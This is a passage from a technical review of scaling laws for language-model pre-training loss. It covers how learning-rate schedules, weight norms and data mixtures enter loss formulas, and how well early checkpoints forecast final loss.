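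These factors could understate or overstate the uncertainty. Mlodozeniec and Frei used a local search, which may have missed more extreme fits, because proving the limits for five constants would have taken too much computation. But some of the range reflects poor optimisation, which would make the factors too large. The standard fits had penalties up to 180% above the minimum, and with 81 or more independent runs, an ordinary statistical test would firmly reject a fit with a squared error that far above the minimum. Denser grids of starting points generally narrowed the range.

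These data are all final losses from separate runs with one seed each, so the factors of 14 to 146 do not apply to a loss trajectory. A fit to a single run has three constants instead of five, and forecasting the run's final loss usually means extrapolating by a factor of about three instead of 300. But the floor and the exponent can still compensate for each other, and a run's checkpoints often cover a narrower range than these collections do. Correlated errors and a changing learning rate make the constants even harder to separate.

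The method is easy to apply to a loss trajectory. In the artificial example, which had three constants, the algorithm found each end of the range in less than a minute. A report could therefore give the highest and lowest forecasts among all acceptable fits, along with the best fit's forecast. The tolerance, which sets how much worse than the best an acceptable fit can be, should depend on the noise and on the effective number of independent checkpoints. With ten independent points, a fit 1% worse than the best is statistically almost indistinguishable from it, so a 1% tolerance would make the range too narrow.

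## How does the learning-rate schedule change the formula?

The learning rate has complicated nearly every fit so far by making mid-run checkpoints look worse than finished models, bending the end of the curve and distorting the floor. These problems arise because the formulas depend only on the number of tokens, D. If two runs process the same text but only one lowers its learning rate, their final losses can differ by several hundredths of a nat, and no function of D alone can give both losses. Other laws take the whole schedule as input, so a researcher can fit them to a run with one schedule and predict the loss under another.

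### Why the loss drops when the rate decays

As described earlier, noisy updates at a high learning rate keep the parameters swinging and raise the average loss. To see by how much, take a single parameter θ with loss ½hθ², where h is the curvature. A step with learning rate η pulls θ towards zero by a fraction ηh and adds random noise with variance η²σ². The pull and the noise balance when the variance of θ is about ησ²/(2h). Multiplying by ½h gives the average extra loss:

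ησ²/4

Training longer at the same learning rate cannot remove this penalty, but halving the rate halves it. The loss falls gradually after the change, because θ takes on the order of 1/(ηh) steps to settle into a narrower range.

A language model has many such directions. The steep ones reach the balance quickly, while some are so flat that the model is still moving down them when training ends. Lowering the learning rate reduces the penalty in the steep directions but slows progress in the flat ones, so the loss falls quickly at first and then hardly at all. A law that includes the schedule needs a term for each effect.

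### The annealing law

Tissue and colleagues first assumed that, at a constant learning rate, the loss falls as a power of the step count toward a floor. They then noticed that the loss curve, the learning-rate curve and the size of the gradients all had similar shapes during decay (also called annealing), so they added a term that lowers the loss as the rate falls. Finally, they replaced the step count with the summed learning rate, because the parameters move much less per step when both the gradients and the rate shrink.

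The third step came from an experiment on timing. They lowered the rate over 100, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 steps and then raised it again. Each time, the loss kept falling for a while after the rate had started to rise, and the lag was more pronounced after steeper decays. They therefore let each cut in the rate take effect gradually:

L(s) = L₀ + A·S₁^(−α) − C·S₂

S₁ = η₁ + η₂ + … + η_s

S₂ = m₁ + m₂ + … + m_s, where m_i = λ·m_(i−1) + (η_(i−1) − η_i)

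S₁ is the sum of the learning rates up to step s, and m_i is a decaying sum of past cuts to the learning rate. The decay factor λ is the fraction of that sum kept at each step. A cut of size Δ contributes Δ·(1 − λ^u)/(1 − λ) to S₂ after u steps. With λ = 0.999, the value used throughout the paper, a cut has 63% of its eventual effect on S₂ within 1,000 steps and 95% within 3,000. With λ = 0, S₂ would be the total fall in the learning rate so far.

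They fitted the four other constants to two runs of 20,000 steps, one at a constant rate and one with a cosine schedule that ended at zero. The model had 594 million parameters, not counting embeddings, and the peak rate was 0.0002. The result was

L = 2.628 + 0.429·S₁^(−0.550) − 0.411·S₂

After 20,000 steps at the constant rate, S₁ is 20,000 × 0.0002 = 4 and S₂ is zero, so the loss is 2.628 + 0.200 = 2.83. After 60,000 steps, S₁ is 12 and the loss is 2.74. Lowering the rate to zero can raise S₂ to at most 0.0002/(1 − 0.999) = 0.2, which reduces the loss by 0.08.

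The table shows the fitted law applied to three schedules. The WSD schedule here lowers the learning rate linearly to zero over the last 20% of steps.

| Schedule | Steps | S₁ | 0.429·S₁^(−0.550) | 0.411·S₂ | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 20,000 | 4.0 | 0.200 | 0 | 2.828 |
| Cosine | 20,000 | 2.0 | 0.293 | 0.081 | 2.840 |
| WSD | 20,000 | 3.6 | 0.212 | 0.062 | 2.778 |
| Constant | 60,000 | 12.0 | 0.109 | 0 | 2.737 |
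| Cosine | 60,000 | 6.0 | 0.160 | 0.082 | 2.706 |
| WSD | 60,000 | 10.8 | 0.116 | 0.075 | 2.669 |

The cosine schedule halves the summed learning rate compared with the constant schedule. In the short training run, this raises the loss slightly more than the decay lowers it, so the constant schedule ends with a lower loss. Tissue and colleagues saw the same result in some of their short runs. In the longer training run, the power-law term has flattened, so halving the sum matters less and the cosine schedule ends with a lower loss than the constant one. WSD reaches the lowest loss at both lengths because it reduces the summed learning rate by only a tenth.

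The long WSD run also shows why a formula in tokens alone fails. The predicted loss is 2.752 when decay begins at 48,000 steps. It falls by 0.083 over the last 12,000 steps, about six times as much as it would at a constant learning rate, and nine-tenths of that fall comes from S₂. A power law fitted to the constant phase would have a floor of 2.628, while the floor for fully decayed models is about 2.55.

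### Tests on unseen schedules

Tissue and colleagues used the same constants to predict whole loss curves for several schedules of 60,000 steps. One schedule raised the learning rate again several times, which neither fitted run had done. The mean error was about 0.2%, or 0.005 nats at these losses. This is small enough to distinguish cosine from WSD, which differ by 0.037 in the table, but it may not be small enough to distinguish two versions of WSD.

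In a more demanding test, one of the annealing law's predictions contradicted a published result. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* had found that 1-sqrt decay, which is steep at first, gives a lower final loss than cosine decay, regardless of the length of the decay phase. The annealing law predicted the same for a decay over the last 10% of training but the reverse for one over the last 50%. Tissue and colleagues trained models for 50,000 steps with both shapes and both lengths, and the results matched both predictions.

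*Scaling and Transferability of Annealing Strategies in Large Language Model Training* (2025) tested a follow-up law on models of 50, 100 and 500 million parameters. Laws fitted to WSD runs predicted cosine runs with mean errors of 0.23 to 0.46%, compared with 0.41 to 0.80% for laws fitted to cosine runs and tested on WSD runs. A likely reason is that a cosine schedule lowers the learning rate so slowly that its loss curve shows little about how quickly the loss responds to a cut. When the decay is slow, the annealing law depends almost entirely on the ratio C/(1 − λ), so estimating C and λ separately requires a sudden decay.

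The annealing law also has a serious flaw because it measures the delay in steps. If an engineer sets the rate to zero, the parameters and the loss stop changing, but S₂ keeps growing for thousands of steps. For a run of 60,000 steps, the fitted law predicts the lowest loss for a schedule that holds the peak rate for about 55,700 steps and then sets it to zero. It predicts that the loss will fall by 0.08 nats over the remaining 4,300 steps, even though the parameters no longer change. Luo and colleagues prove that minimising the annealing law leads to a collapsed schedule of this kind. The law is therefore safer for predicting the loss of ordinary schedules than for designing new ones.

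### Building up the multi-power law

Luo and colleagues started by comparing runs at the same summed learning rate instead of the same step. If the steps are small, training resembles a smooth movement downhill, and the summed rate measures how far it has gone. They describe a run at the constant peak rate by

L₀ + A·(S₁ + S_W)^(−α)

S₁ now sums only the learning rates after the warmup, and S_W is the sum of the rates during it. For any other schedule, the loss reduction is the gap between this curve and the actual loss at the same summed rate. This reduction was roughly proportional to how far the rate had fallen. But a proportional rule predicts that the loss drops instantly when the rate drops suddenly, while real losses take time to fall.

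The delay can be measured with two-stage schedules, in which the rate changes only once. In one example, the rate was 0.0003 for 8,000 steps and then 0.00009. The next 3,000 steps add 0.27 to the summed rate, as much as 900 steps at the old rate, so the loss at step 11,000 was compared with the constant run's loss at step 8,900. The reduction in loss grew quickly at first and then ever more slowly. An exponential curve fitted to it levels off at 0.079 nats within a few hundred steps, but the measured reduction kept growing. A power law fitted better, with a limit of 0.13 nats, of which it would reach only 0.095 after 30,000 steps. The annealing law implies an exponential response to a sudden cut, so it misses this slow growth.

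They then varied the two rates and the length of the first stage. The size of the eventual reduction was proportional to the cut in the rate. Its speed depended mainly on the new rate, and the length of the first stage made little difference. After x steps at the new rate, the reduction was approximately

B·(η_A − η_B)·[1 − (1 + C·η_B^(1−γ)·x)^(−β)]

where η_A and η_B are the old and new rates. In a schedule with many short stages of 90 steps each, every cut followed nearly the same pattern regardless of what came before it. Luo and colleagues therefore treat any schedule as a series of tiny cuts, one per step, and add up their effects:

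L(t) = L₀ + A·(S₁(t) + S_W)^(−α) − B·Σₖ (η_(k−1) − η_k)·[1 − (1 + C·η_k^(−γ)·S_k(t))^(−β)], for k = 1 to t

S_k(t) is the sum of the learning rates from step k to step t. The expression in square brackets is the fraction of a learning-rate cut's eventual reduction in loss that has occurred by step t. It starts near 0 and approaches 1 as a power law. This fraction depends on the later learning rates, not the number of later steps, so it almost stops growing when the rate is close to zero, provided γ is less than 1. This removes the main flaw of the annealing law, but the formula has seven constants.

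### How well the multi-power law predicts

Luo and colleagues fitted the law to three curves for each of three model sizes: a constant and a cosine run of 24,000 steps, and a two-stage run of 16,000 steps whose second rate was 0.3 times the first. They tested it on constant and cosine runs of 72,000 steps, on WSD runs of 24,000 steps with exponential and linear decay, and on two-stage runs with larger and smaller cuts. They fitted the annealing law to the same curves for comparison. The errors on the test runs were:

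| Parameters | Law | R² | Mean absolute error | RMSE | Mean relative error | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 million | Annealing | 0.9904 | 0.0047 | 0.0060 | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| 25 million | Multi-power | 0.9975 | 0.0039 | 0.0046 | 0.12% | 0.40% |
| 100 million | Annealing | 0.9959 | 0.0068 | 0.0095 | 0.22% | 0.94% |
| 100 million | Multi-power | 0.9982 | 0.0038 | 0.0051 | 0.13% | 0.58% |
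| 400 million | Annealing | 0.9962 | 0.0071 | 0.0094 | 0.25% | 1.00% |
| 400 million | Multi-power | 0.9971 | 0.0053 | 0.0070 | 0.19% | 0.70% |

The multi-power law has the lower error in every comparison, with an RMSE 23 to 46% below that of the annealing law. Its extra constants do not explain this advantage, because they would guarantee a closer fit only on the three fitted curves. But the difference is only 0.001 to 0.004 nats, far less than either law's improvement over a formula that ignores the schedule. Both laws also have errors several times the seed noise, which was about 0.001 nats in Luo and colleagues' runs, so some systematic error remains.

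The law also predicted the loss in 72,000-step runs where the learning rate rose and fell in regular cycles or moved between randomly chosen values, although its derivation assumes that the rate never rises. In another test, Luo and colleagues predicted the final loss of a 400-million-parameter model trained for 128,000 steps with a cosine schedule. They fitted the multi-power law to two complete 24,000-step loss curves, and its error was less than a third of that of a power law fitted to the final losses of six cosine runs. Those six runs used about five times as much compute as the two used for the multi-power law.

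They then searched for the schedule with the lowest predicted final loss. This is a harsh test of a formula, because the search favours schedules whose loss the formula underestimates. The resulting schedule resembled WSD, even though the law was fitted without any WSD runs. The learning rate stayed at its peak and then decayed as about (1 − x)^1.5, where x is the completed fraction of the decay phase, ending below a twentieth of the peak. Models trained this way finished with a loss more than 0.02 nats below the cosine runs, and also beat models trained on WSD schedules with carefully tuned decay lengths.

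### What the quadratic theorem explains

Luo and colleagues prove that a very similar law holds for stochastic gradient descent, a simple optimiser, on a quadratic loss. The proof uses the balance between pull and noise described earlier. In a direction with curvature h, the starting error contributes a loss that shrinks as e^(−2h·S₁). After a cut in the learning rate, the gap between the noise penalty and its new, lower value shrinks as e^(−2h·S_k). Adding up these exponentials over all directions gives a power law if flat directions are common enough that the number with curvature h follows a power law.

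The theorem also requires the noise and the starting errors to depend on curvature roughly as power laws. If the number of directions varies as h^(−ν), the noise as h^(−ρ) and the squared starting error as h^(−κ), then α = 2 − ν − κ and β = 1 − ν − ρ. The exponents for progress and for the response to a cut therefore come from different properties of the problem, so there is no reason to expect them to be equal.

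In the theorem, L₀ is proportional to the peak learning rate. It includes the extra loss from noise at that rate, which the decay term later removes. So L₀ in a schedule-aware law is neither the entropy of text nor the lowest loss a finished model can reach.

The theorem makes the form of the law plausible but does not derive it for language models. It holds only if the learning rate is small and the summed rate is large, and it does not cover Adam. Its formula also lacks the factor η_k^(−γ), although Luo and colleagues found that the speed of the response clearly depends on the new rate. They suspect that changing the learning rate of a real network also changes the curvature of the loss around it, whereas a quadratic loss has the same curvature everywhere.

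### What should measure progress?

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression*, treat the summed learning rate as a clock and call it intrinsic time, t. They study a regression problem in which the importance of successive features falls as a power law. Their functional scaling law takes the following form when applied to a training run:

L_k = L_∞ + e(t_k) + Σⱼ K(t_k − tⱼ)·ηⱼ², for j = 0 to k

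The signal-learning term e(t) is the excess loss that would remain if training had no noise. It falls roughly as t^(−s), where a larger s means an easier task. The sum accounts for noise. Each step j adds noise in proportion to the square of its learning rate, and the forgetting kernel K gives the fraction of that noise that still affects the loss at step k. K falls as a power of the intrinsic time since step j.

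Higher learning rates speed up both learning and the forgetting of earlier noise, but they also add more noise. *Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws* (2026) expresses this trade-off as areas under the learning-rate curve. The total area determines how much the model learns, and the area remaining after a step determines how much of that step's noise the model can forget. If two schedules have the same total area, their predicted losses differ only in the noise term. This favours low rates near the end, when little training remains to forget new noise.

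The functional law is closely related to the multi-power law. Let G(u) be the total of K from 0 to u, and treat the sum over steps as an integral over intrinsic time. Integration by parts turns the noise term into

η₀·G(t) − Σₖ (η_(k−1) − η_k)·G(S_k)

The first part is the noise penalty at the peak rate, which soon becomes nearly constant. The second part subtracts a benefit for every cut in the rate. G levels off as a power law, like the bracket in the multi-power law. Li, Chen and colleagues started from theory and Luo and colleagues from experiments, so this agreement is good evidence for the general form. The functional law, like the quadratic theorem, lacks the factor η_k^(−γ).

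To test the law on language models, Li, Chen and colleagues trained models of 400 million and 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens. They fitted the law to a single run per model, in which the learning rate fell by a factor of √10 after 80% of the tokens and again after 90%. The fitted laws closely followed the loss curves of the cosine and WSD runs. One run was enough, probably because its sudden cuts show how fast the loss responds to a change in the learning rate.

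Their theory also implies that the schedule can change the exponent across finished runs. In the regression problem, if the model is large enough not to limit the result, a constant rate gives an excess loss of roughly (γD)^(−s) + γσ², where γ is now the learning rate divided by the batch size. Raising γ speeds up learning but adds noise. With the best γ for each D, both terms are proportional to D^(−s/(s+1)). With WSD, the excess loss on hard tasks falls as D^(−s). For s = 0.5, ten times as much data reduces the excess loss by a factor of 3.2 under WSD but only 2.2 at the best constant rate. This result is for regression, whereas the study of diffusion language models described earlier found that decay changed final losses only by a constant factor.

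### The effective learning rate

The summed learning rate is still an imperfect measure of training progress, because the same learning rate can have different effects at different times. Many weight matrices in a language model feed into normalisation layers, which rescale the matrices' outputs, so doubling all the weights in such a matrix hardly changes the model's predictions. The direction of the weights matters more than their size, and an update of a given length changes the direction of large weights less than that of small ones. Weights usually grow during training unless something restrains them, so a constant learning rate has less and less effect.

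In August 2026, Liu, Zheng and colleagues tested whether the relevant quantity is the effective learning rate,

η_eff = η/‖W‖

where ‖W‖ is the norm of a weight matrix, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. They trained a reference model with a WSD schedule and recorded its effective rate. Then they trained three more with quite different nominal rates, which rose, fell or oscillated. After every step, they rescaled the weights so that the effective rate matched the reference run exactly. All four runs had the same starting parameters and saw the data in the same order.

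The loss curves were nearly identical. For a 124-million-parameter model, the mean differences from the reference run were 0.0018, 0.0025 and 0.0026 nats. Across 26 such comparisons, covering three optimisers, three datasets and models of roughly 100 million to 1 billion parameters, the median was 0.0025 and none reached 0.005. In the 124-million-parameter model, changing only the random seed made more than four times as much difference.

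Liu, Zheng and colleagues used the finding to explain weight decay, a technique that shrinks all weights slightly at every step. Under the same learning rates, a run with weight decay and a run without it had different loss curves. When the researchers adjusted only the learning rate of the run without weight decay to match the other run's effective rate, the mean difference between the curves was 0.0048 nats. Weight decay seems to influence the loss mainly by keeping the weights small and the effective rate high.

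The functional law predicts that a higher effective learning rate speeds up learning but also adds noise, which can hide the benefit until the rate decays. In a 135-million-parameter model, a run with weight decay ended with a higher loss than one without it when the learning-rate decay phase took up 10% of training. Extending that phase to 30% gave the run with weight decay the lower final loss.

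The match is not exact, and nobody has fully explained it. Removing a normalisation step inside the attention mechanism raised the mean difference from 0.0023 to 0.0052 nats. Fixing the adjustable scales in the remaining normalisation layers as well raised it to 0.0184. The second change makes the network's output less sensitive to the size of its weights, so by the simple argument about normalisation, the match should have been closer.

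### Predicting losses with the effective rate

Matching two runs is easier than predicting a new one, so Liu, Zheng and colleagues tested the functional law on schedules it had not been fitted to. They fitted the law twice to the same four runs of a 124-million-parameter model, once with nominal and once with effective learning rates. Some of these runs used weight decay and some did not. They then tested the law on four more runs with other schedules, again with and without weight decay. Two final runs used Hyperball, which holds each weight matrix at a fixed norm. Each run lasted 42,000 steps, and both versions of the law had seven constants.

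| Runs | Number | RMSE with nominal rate | RMSE with effective rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in the fit | 4 | 0.0183 | 0.0131 |
| Held out, same methods | 4 | 0.0239 | 0.0133 |
| Held out, Hyperball | 2 | 0.2508 | 0.0212 |

With Hyperball, the nominal rate gives an error almost twelve times as large as the effective rate does, but this comparison exaggerates the nominal rate's weakness. Hyperball rescales every update, so its learning rate means something different from an ordinary one, and constants fitted to one cannot be expected to suit the other. The middle row gives a fairer comparison, and there the effective rate reduces the error by 44%. Even this advantage may be smaller for someone who always trains with the same weight decay, because the law with nominal rates has a problem when weight decay varies. It predicts the same loss for runs with and without weight decay if their schedules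 match, so it cannot fit both.

The effective rate is also less practical for forecasting, because it depends on the weights' norms, which emerge only during training, while the nominal schedule is known before the run starts. Liu, Zheng and colleagues gave the law the effective rates they had recorded in each test run. A forecast made before the run would also have to predict the norms, and its error would presumably be larger. This is less of a problem for methods that control the norms directly, such as Hyperball. In *Puro-2B*, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model with Hyperball, and accordingly refitted the multi-power law to effective rates to analyse their schedules.

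The functional law's RMSE of 0.0133 is about two to three times that of the multi-power law in Luo and colleagues' tests. This does not show that the functional law is worse, because the models, schedules and smoothing were different, and only the functional law was fitted to runs with and without weight decay together.

### What these laws leave out

None of these formulas describes the loss during warmup. Tissue and colleagues count the warmup steps as if the learning rate were already at its peak. Luo and colleagues use the actual sum of the learning rates, Li, Chen and colleagues fit only the loss after warmup, and Liu, Zheng and colleagues discard the first 2,000 steps. The treatment of warmup has little effect on the predicted loss for the rest of the run. In the fitted annealing law, counting a 500-step warmup correctly would change the predicted loss at 60,000 steps by about 0.0003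 nats.

A bigger gap is that neither law covers changes in the peak learning rate. Tissue and colleagues state that their constants hold for one peak rate only. At other peak rates, the same constants would always predict a lower loss for a higher peak, because doubling the peak doubles both S₁ and the gain from full decay. In reality, L₀ would rise with the noise, and training would eventually become unstable. The multi-power law has to be refitted for each peak rate, and its average R² on 25-million-parameter models fell from 0.9975 at a peak of 0.0003 to 0.9940 at 0.0006.

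Engineers therefore need a separate rule for choosing the peak. Many assume that the best rate follows a power law in model size and training length. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training*, using models of 22 to 707 million parameters and 5 to 100 billion tokens. On logarithmic axes, the best nominal rate curved upwards at large scales, while the best effective rate, measured as the change in the direction of the weights per step, stayed close to a straight line. They then predicted the best rate for the largest model and 100 billion tokens from shorter runs that used 13% of the compute of one full run. The prediction from effective rates gave a loss 0.0005 nats above the best, compared with 0.0066 nats for the prediction from nominal rates. When the shorter runs used 55% of the compute, the two gaps were almost equal.

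Batch size affects both noise and progress. When Luo and colleagues halved or doubled the batch size, the form of the multi-power law still worked, but only with new constants. In the functional law, noise depends on the learning rate divided by the batch size. Doubling the batch size halves both the noise and the number of steps per token, so as a function of tokens it has the same effect as halving the learning rate. If this carried over from regression to Adam, the doubling of OPEN-1B's batch size at 360 billion tokens would have acted as an extra cut in the learning rate. *From Spectra to Joint Schedules in LLM Pre-training* extends the functional law to runs that change both quantities. *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz* replaces the formula with a neural network trained to predict the loss from the full list of settings. This can cover many more hyperparameters,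 but it produces no floor or exponent to interpret.

All these laws also assume that the mixture of training data stays the same. Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, studied what happens when it changes. They trained language models on text and then switched to a mixture of text and images. A power law in tokens no longer described the loss on text, so they added a shift that grows after the switch and then levels off:

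1 − (1 + c·D′/τ)^(−β)

D′ is the number of tokens since the switch, τ sets the pace of the shift in loss, and c depends on the mixture. The formula multiplies this expression by the size of the eventual shift. With 80% image captions in the new mixture, the fitted constants imply that the loss on text would eventually rise by about 0.22 nats, nearly three times the reduction from fully decaying the learning rate in Tissue and colleagues' example.

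The expression has the same form as the multi-power law's response to a learning-rate cut, so a loss curve alone may not show whether the data or the learning rate caused a change in loss. According to Luo, Cui and colleagues, pre-training commonly ends with a shorter phase that combines new data with a decaying learning rate. Fitting a schedule-aware law to such a run would count the effect of the new data as part of the effect of the decay, so the fitted constants would be wrong for any run that decays the rate without changing the data.

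## Can a fit to the early part of a run predict the rest?

With a reliable early forecast, an engineer could stop a poor run, or choose between two settings, after a small part of the training. Several groups report good forecasts from the first 10 to 25% of a run, though earlier sections gave reasons for doubt. Early checkpoints barely separate the floor from the exponent, most of the learning-rate decay is still to come, and Choshen and colleagues needed up to 30% of a run to predict its final loss reliably. Of the groups that report good forecasts, one included the decay in its formula and the others trained without decay.

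### The Temporal Scaling Law

The Temporal Scaling Law, which Xiong and colleagues published in 2024, was an early attempt. It starts from how the loss varies within a text. A model has little context for predicting the first few tokens, so its loss there is high, and the loss falls as the context grows. At any one checkpoint, the average loss at token position i is close to

L_i = a₀/(1 + a₁·i) + a₂

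Here a₂ is the loss the model approaches with a long context, a₀ is roughly the extra loss at the start of a text, and a₁ sets how quickly the loss falls as the context grows. For example, with a₀ = 3, a₁ = 0.1 and a₂ = 2.5, the loss is 5.23 nats at the first position, 2.77 at the hundredth and 2.53 at the thousandth. The average over 1,024 positions is 2.63, which is 0.13 above a₂. Xiong and colleagues report that this formula fitted over 99% of their checkpoints with an R² above 0.95.

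Each checkpoint therefore has its own a₀, a₁ and a₂, and the next step is to describe how these three values change with the number of training tokens, D:

a₀(D) = α₀·log(α₁·log D + α₂) + α₃

a₁(D) = β₀/(1 + β₁·D) + β₂

Both values change quickly at first, then level off and fluctuate. Xiong and colleagues attribute the fluctuations to the first position in each text, where the model has no context. They freeze both values once the change is less than 0.0001 per billion tokens. They call the token count at which this happens the separation point, D_sep.

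Before the separation point, a₂ has the same kind of formula as a₀, with constants γ₀ to γ₃. After it, the formula is

a₂(D) = γ₄·cos(γ₅·D + γ₆) + γ₇

They chose a cosine because it fitted best of the common functions they tried. The fitted γ₅ was close to π divided by the total number of tokens, so a₂ follows half a cosine wave over the run, as the learning rate does. They average L_i over all positions to get the loss of the whole text.

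Only a₂ changes after the separation point, so the law implies that every position improves at the same rate from then on. In models of 468 million and 1.2 billion parameters, this was roughly true between 140 and 160 billion tokens, but between 20 and 40 billion the first positions improved less than the others.

### How the law fills in the unseen part

Someone who stops after 10% of a run has usually not reached the separation point, and so has no data from the cosine phase. The forecast then takes five steps:

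1. Measure the loss at every position for each checkpoint so far, and fit a₀, a₁ and a₂ to each.
2. Fit the formulas for a₀(D) and a₁(D), discard outliers and fit again. Extend both curves until they are flat enough to meet the threshold, which gives an estimate of D_sep.
3. Fit the early formula for a₂ and extend it to the same point.
4. Take γ₅ and γ₆ from the planned schedule, so that half a cosine wave starts at the end of the warmup.
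5. Choose γ₄ and γ₇ so that a₂ has the same value and the same slope on both sides of D_sep.

The last step is what supplies the two unknown constants. Let s be the rate at which a₂ is falling at the separation point, D_total the length of the run, D_w the length of the warmup, and θ = π·(D_sep − D_w)/D_total. Matching the slopes gives γ₄ = s·D_total/(π·sin θ). The fall that remains until the end of the run is then almost exactly

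s·(D_total/π)·cot(θ/2)

The forecast thus depends on one extrapolated slope, multiplied by a factor that grows quickly if the separation point is early. OPEN-1B allows a rough check, because it also had a cosine schedule over 400 billion tokens. The table takes the slope from the curve fitted earlier to its held-out losses, 2.43 + 1.66·D^(−0.40), and treats it as the slope of a₂:

| Assumed separation point (billion tokens) | Slope (nats per billion tokens) | Predicted further fall | Predicted final loss |
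|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.00105 | 0.32 | 2.38 |
| 150 | 0.00060 | 0.11 | 2.54 |
| 200 | 0.00040 | 0.05 | 2.58 |

The measured final loss was 2.58. Half a cosine wave falls fastest in the middle, so with an early separation point the predicted loss falls faster and faster until 200 billion tokens, whereas OPEN-1B's measured loss fell more and more slowly throughout. OPEN-1B's separation point is unknown because its published losses are averages over all positions. The 468-million and 1.2-billion-parameter models had passed theirs by 140 billion tokens, and a separation point there would make the forecast for OPEN-1B well off. Once there are checkpoints from beyond the separation point, Xiong and colleagues adjust γ₄ and γ₇ to fit them, which should make the forecast less fragile.

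### Fits and forecasts

Xiong and colleagues developed the law on two small models, with 9.8 million and 58 million parameters, and tested its forecasts on models with 468 million, 1.2 billion and 6.7 billion. All five trained on 400 billion tokens of the Pile, a collection of English text from 22 sources, with a peak learning rate of 0.0003. They used two validation sets. The first contains 800 sequences of 1,024 tokens from each source, about 18 million tokens in all. They used the second, which consists of news-like web pages from the C4 corpus, to test the law on text unlike the training data.

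The R² values for complete runs of the two small models were:

| Parameters | Validation set | Power law with a floor | Temporal Scaling Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 million | Pile | 0.632 | 0.986 |
| 9.8 million | C4 news | 0.705 | 0.980 |
| 58 million | Pile | 0.761 | 0.996 |
| 58 million | C4 news | 0.768 | 0.995 |

For the three larger models, they fitted the Temporal Scaling Law to the first 10, 20, 30 or 40% of the run and predicted the rest. Its mean squared error stayed below 0.01 in every case. The baselines, a power law with a floor and the reciprocal and logarithmic formulas described earlier, did much worse. For the 1.2-billion-parameter model, the Temporal Scaling Law had an R² of 0.87 when fitted to the first 10% of the run, compared with −1.26 for the power law, −3.47 for the reciprocal formula and −1.02 for the logarithmic one. A negative R² means that the predictions were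 less accurate than a horizontal line at the average of the later losses, although that average isn't known in advance.

### Is the comparison fair?

A complete fit of the Temporal Scaling Law has 15 constants: four for a₀, three for a₁ and eight for a₂. Two of them are redundant, because multiplying α₁ and α₂ by the same number only adds a constant, which a change in α₃ can cancel, and the early formula for a₂ has the same property. That leaves 13, compared with three for the power law with a floor. A forecast made before the separation point has nine, because the planned schedule and the continuity conditions fix the other four.

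The extra constants in the Temporal Scaling Law make the R² values for complete runs hard to compare, but they don't automatically make its forecasts of unseen losses better. The law does have an advantage in forecasting because it includes the length and shape of the cosine schedule. The three baselines contain only the token count, so they would give the same forecast for a run whose learning rate never decayed. A fairer baseline would be a short formula for the average loss with a term for the schedule, such as the annealing law of Tissue and colleagues. Without such a baseline, it is unclear from the results whether an accurate forecast needs the losses at separate positions.

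The power law's R² of 0.63 to 0.77 is also far below the 0.9996 it reached on OPEN-1B, which had a cosine schedule of the same length. This is probably because the runs were so long for such small models that most of the late improvement came from the falling learning rate. Even the 58-million-parameter model was trained on about 6,900 tokens per parameter, compared with 250 for OPEN-1B.

A short calculation supports this explanation. Suppose the loss fell exactly along half a cosine wave, with evenly spaced checkpoints. A power law with a floor cannot follow the wave's slow start. The closest it can come is a very small exponent, where the curve is nearly logarithmic. The correlation between ln D and the cosine then gives an R² of

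2·(Si(π)/π)² ≈ 0.70

where Si(π) = 1.852 is the integral of sin(t)/t from 0 to π. For a loss that fell in a straight line, the figure would be 0.75. The reported values lie around these two numbers, so they are about what one would expect if the schedule controlled most of the curve.

The value of 0.63 is lower than either, so the optimiser may also have stopped before finding the best constants, a real risk when the best exponent is close to zero. Refitting from several starting points would show whether it did. In any case, the table covers only the two models for which a power law should work worst. The models used in the forecasts had between 60 and 855 tokens per parameter.

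### Choosing a data mixture

Xiong and colleagues then used the law to choose the proportions of the 22 training data sources. They tried random proportions on the 58-million-parameter model and kept the five mixtures with the best average benchmark scores. They trained the 468-million and 1.2-billion-parameter models on each mixture for 10 billion tokens, predicted the loss at 400 billion and picked the mixture with the lowest predicted loss. For each model, the five short runs together used an eighth as many tokens as one complete run.

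They compared this choice with two simpler ones: the mixture that was best on the small model, and the mixture with the lowest measured loss at 10 billion tokens. Both simple rules picked the same mixture, and the law picked a different one. After complete runs, the perplexities were:

| Parameters | Validation set | Simple rules' mixture | Law's mixture | Difference in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
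| 468 million | Pile | 8.65 | 8.58 | 0.008 |
| 468 million | C4 news | 11.92 | 11.77 | 0.013 |
| 1.2 billion | Pile | 7.55 | 7.50 | 0.007 |
| 1.2 billion | C4 news | 10.29 | 10.17 | 0.012 |

The law's mixture did better each time, and also gave better scores on 12 of 14 benchmark results. But the differences are much smaller than the error that Xiong and colleagues report. Their mean squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 0.1 nats, about twelve times the difference of 0.008.

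That bound probably overstates the error. OPEN-1B's losses between 50 and 400 billion tokens have a standard deviation of 0.063 nats. If the 1.2-billion-parameter model's later losses varied as much, an R² of 0.87 would mean a typical error of about 0.02 nats, which is still larger than the difference between any two mixtures in the table. The forecasts for the mixtures were also made 2.5% of the way through the run, much earlier than the 10% for which Xiong and colleagues report errors.

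The choice could still have been sound, because ranking two runs requires less accuracy than predicting the loss of either. The law ranked the mixtures differently from the measured loss at 10 billion tokens, so the decision came from the extrapolated part of the curve, where the law must have predicted a faster fall for the mixture it ranked first. But there was only one decision for each of two model sizes, so the result could easily be luck. A random choice between two mixtures would be right both times in one case out of four.

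### Forecasts without learning-rate decay

Three studies from 2026 avoided learning-rate decay. In May, Defazio forecast the loss of a 500-million-parameter model over a run of 500 billion tokens. He used Schedule-Free learning, which replaces the decay with weight averaging. He dropped the first 5% of the run, fitted a/√(t + b) + c to the next 10%, and predicted the remaining 85%, a nearly sevenfold extrapolation in tokens.

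Defazio describes the predicted and measured losses as near identical but gives no error figure. The fitted floor c was 2.072 nats. It was 1.887 nats in a fit to the last three quarters of a 40-billion-token run of a 2-billion-parameter model.

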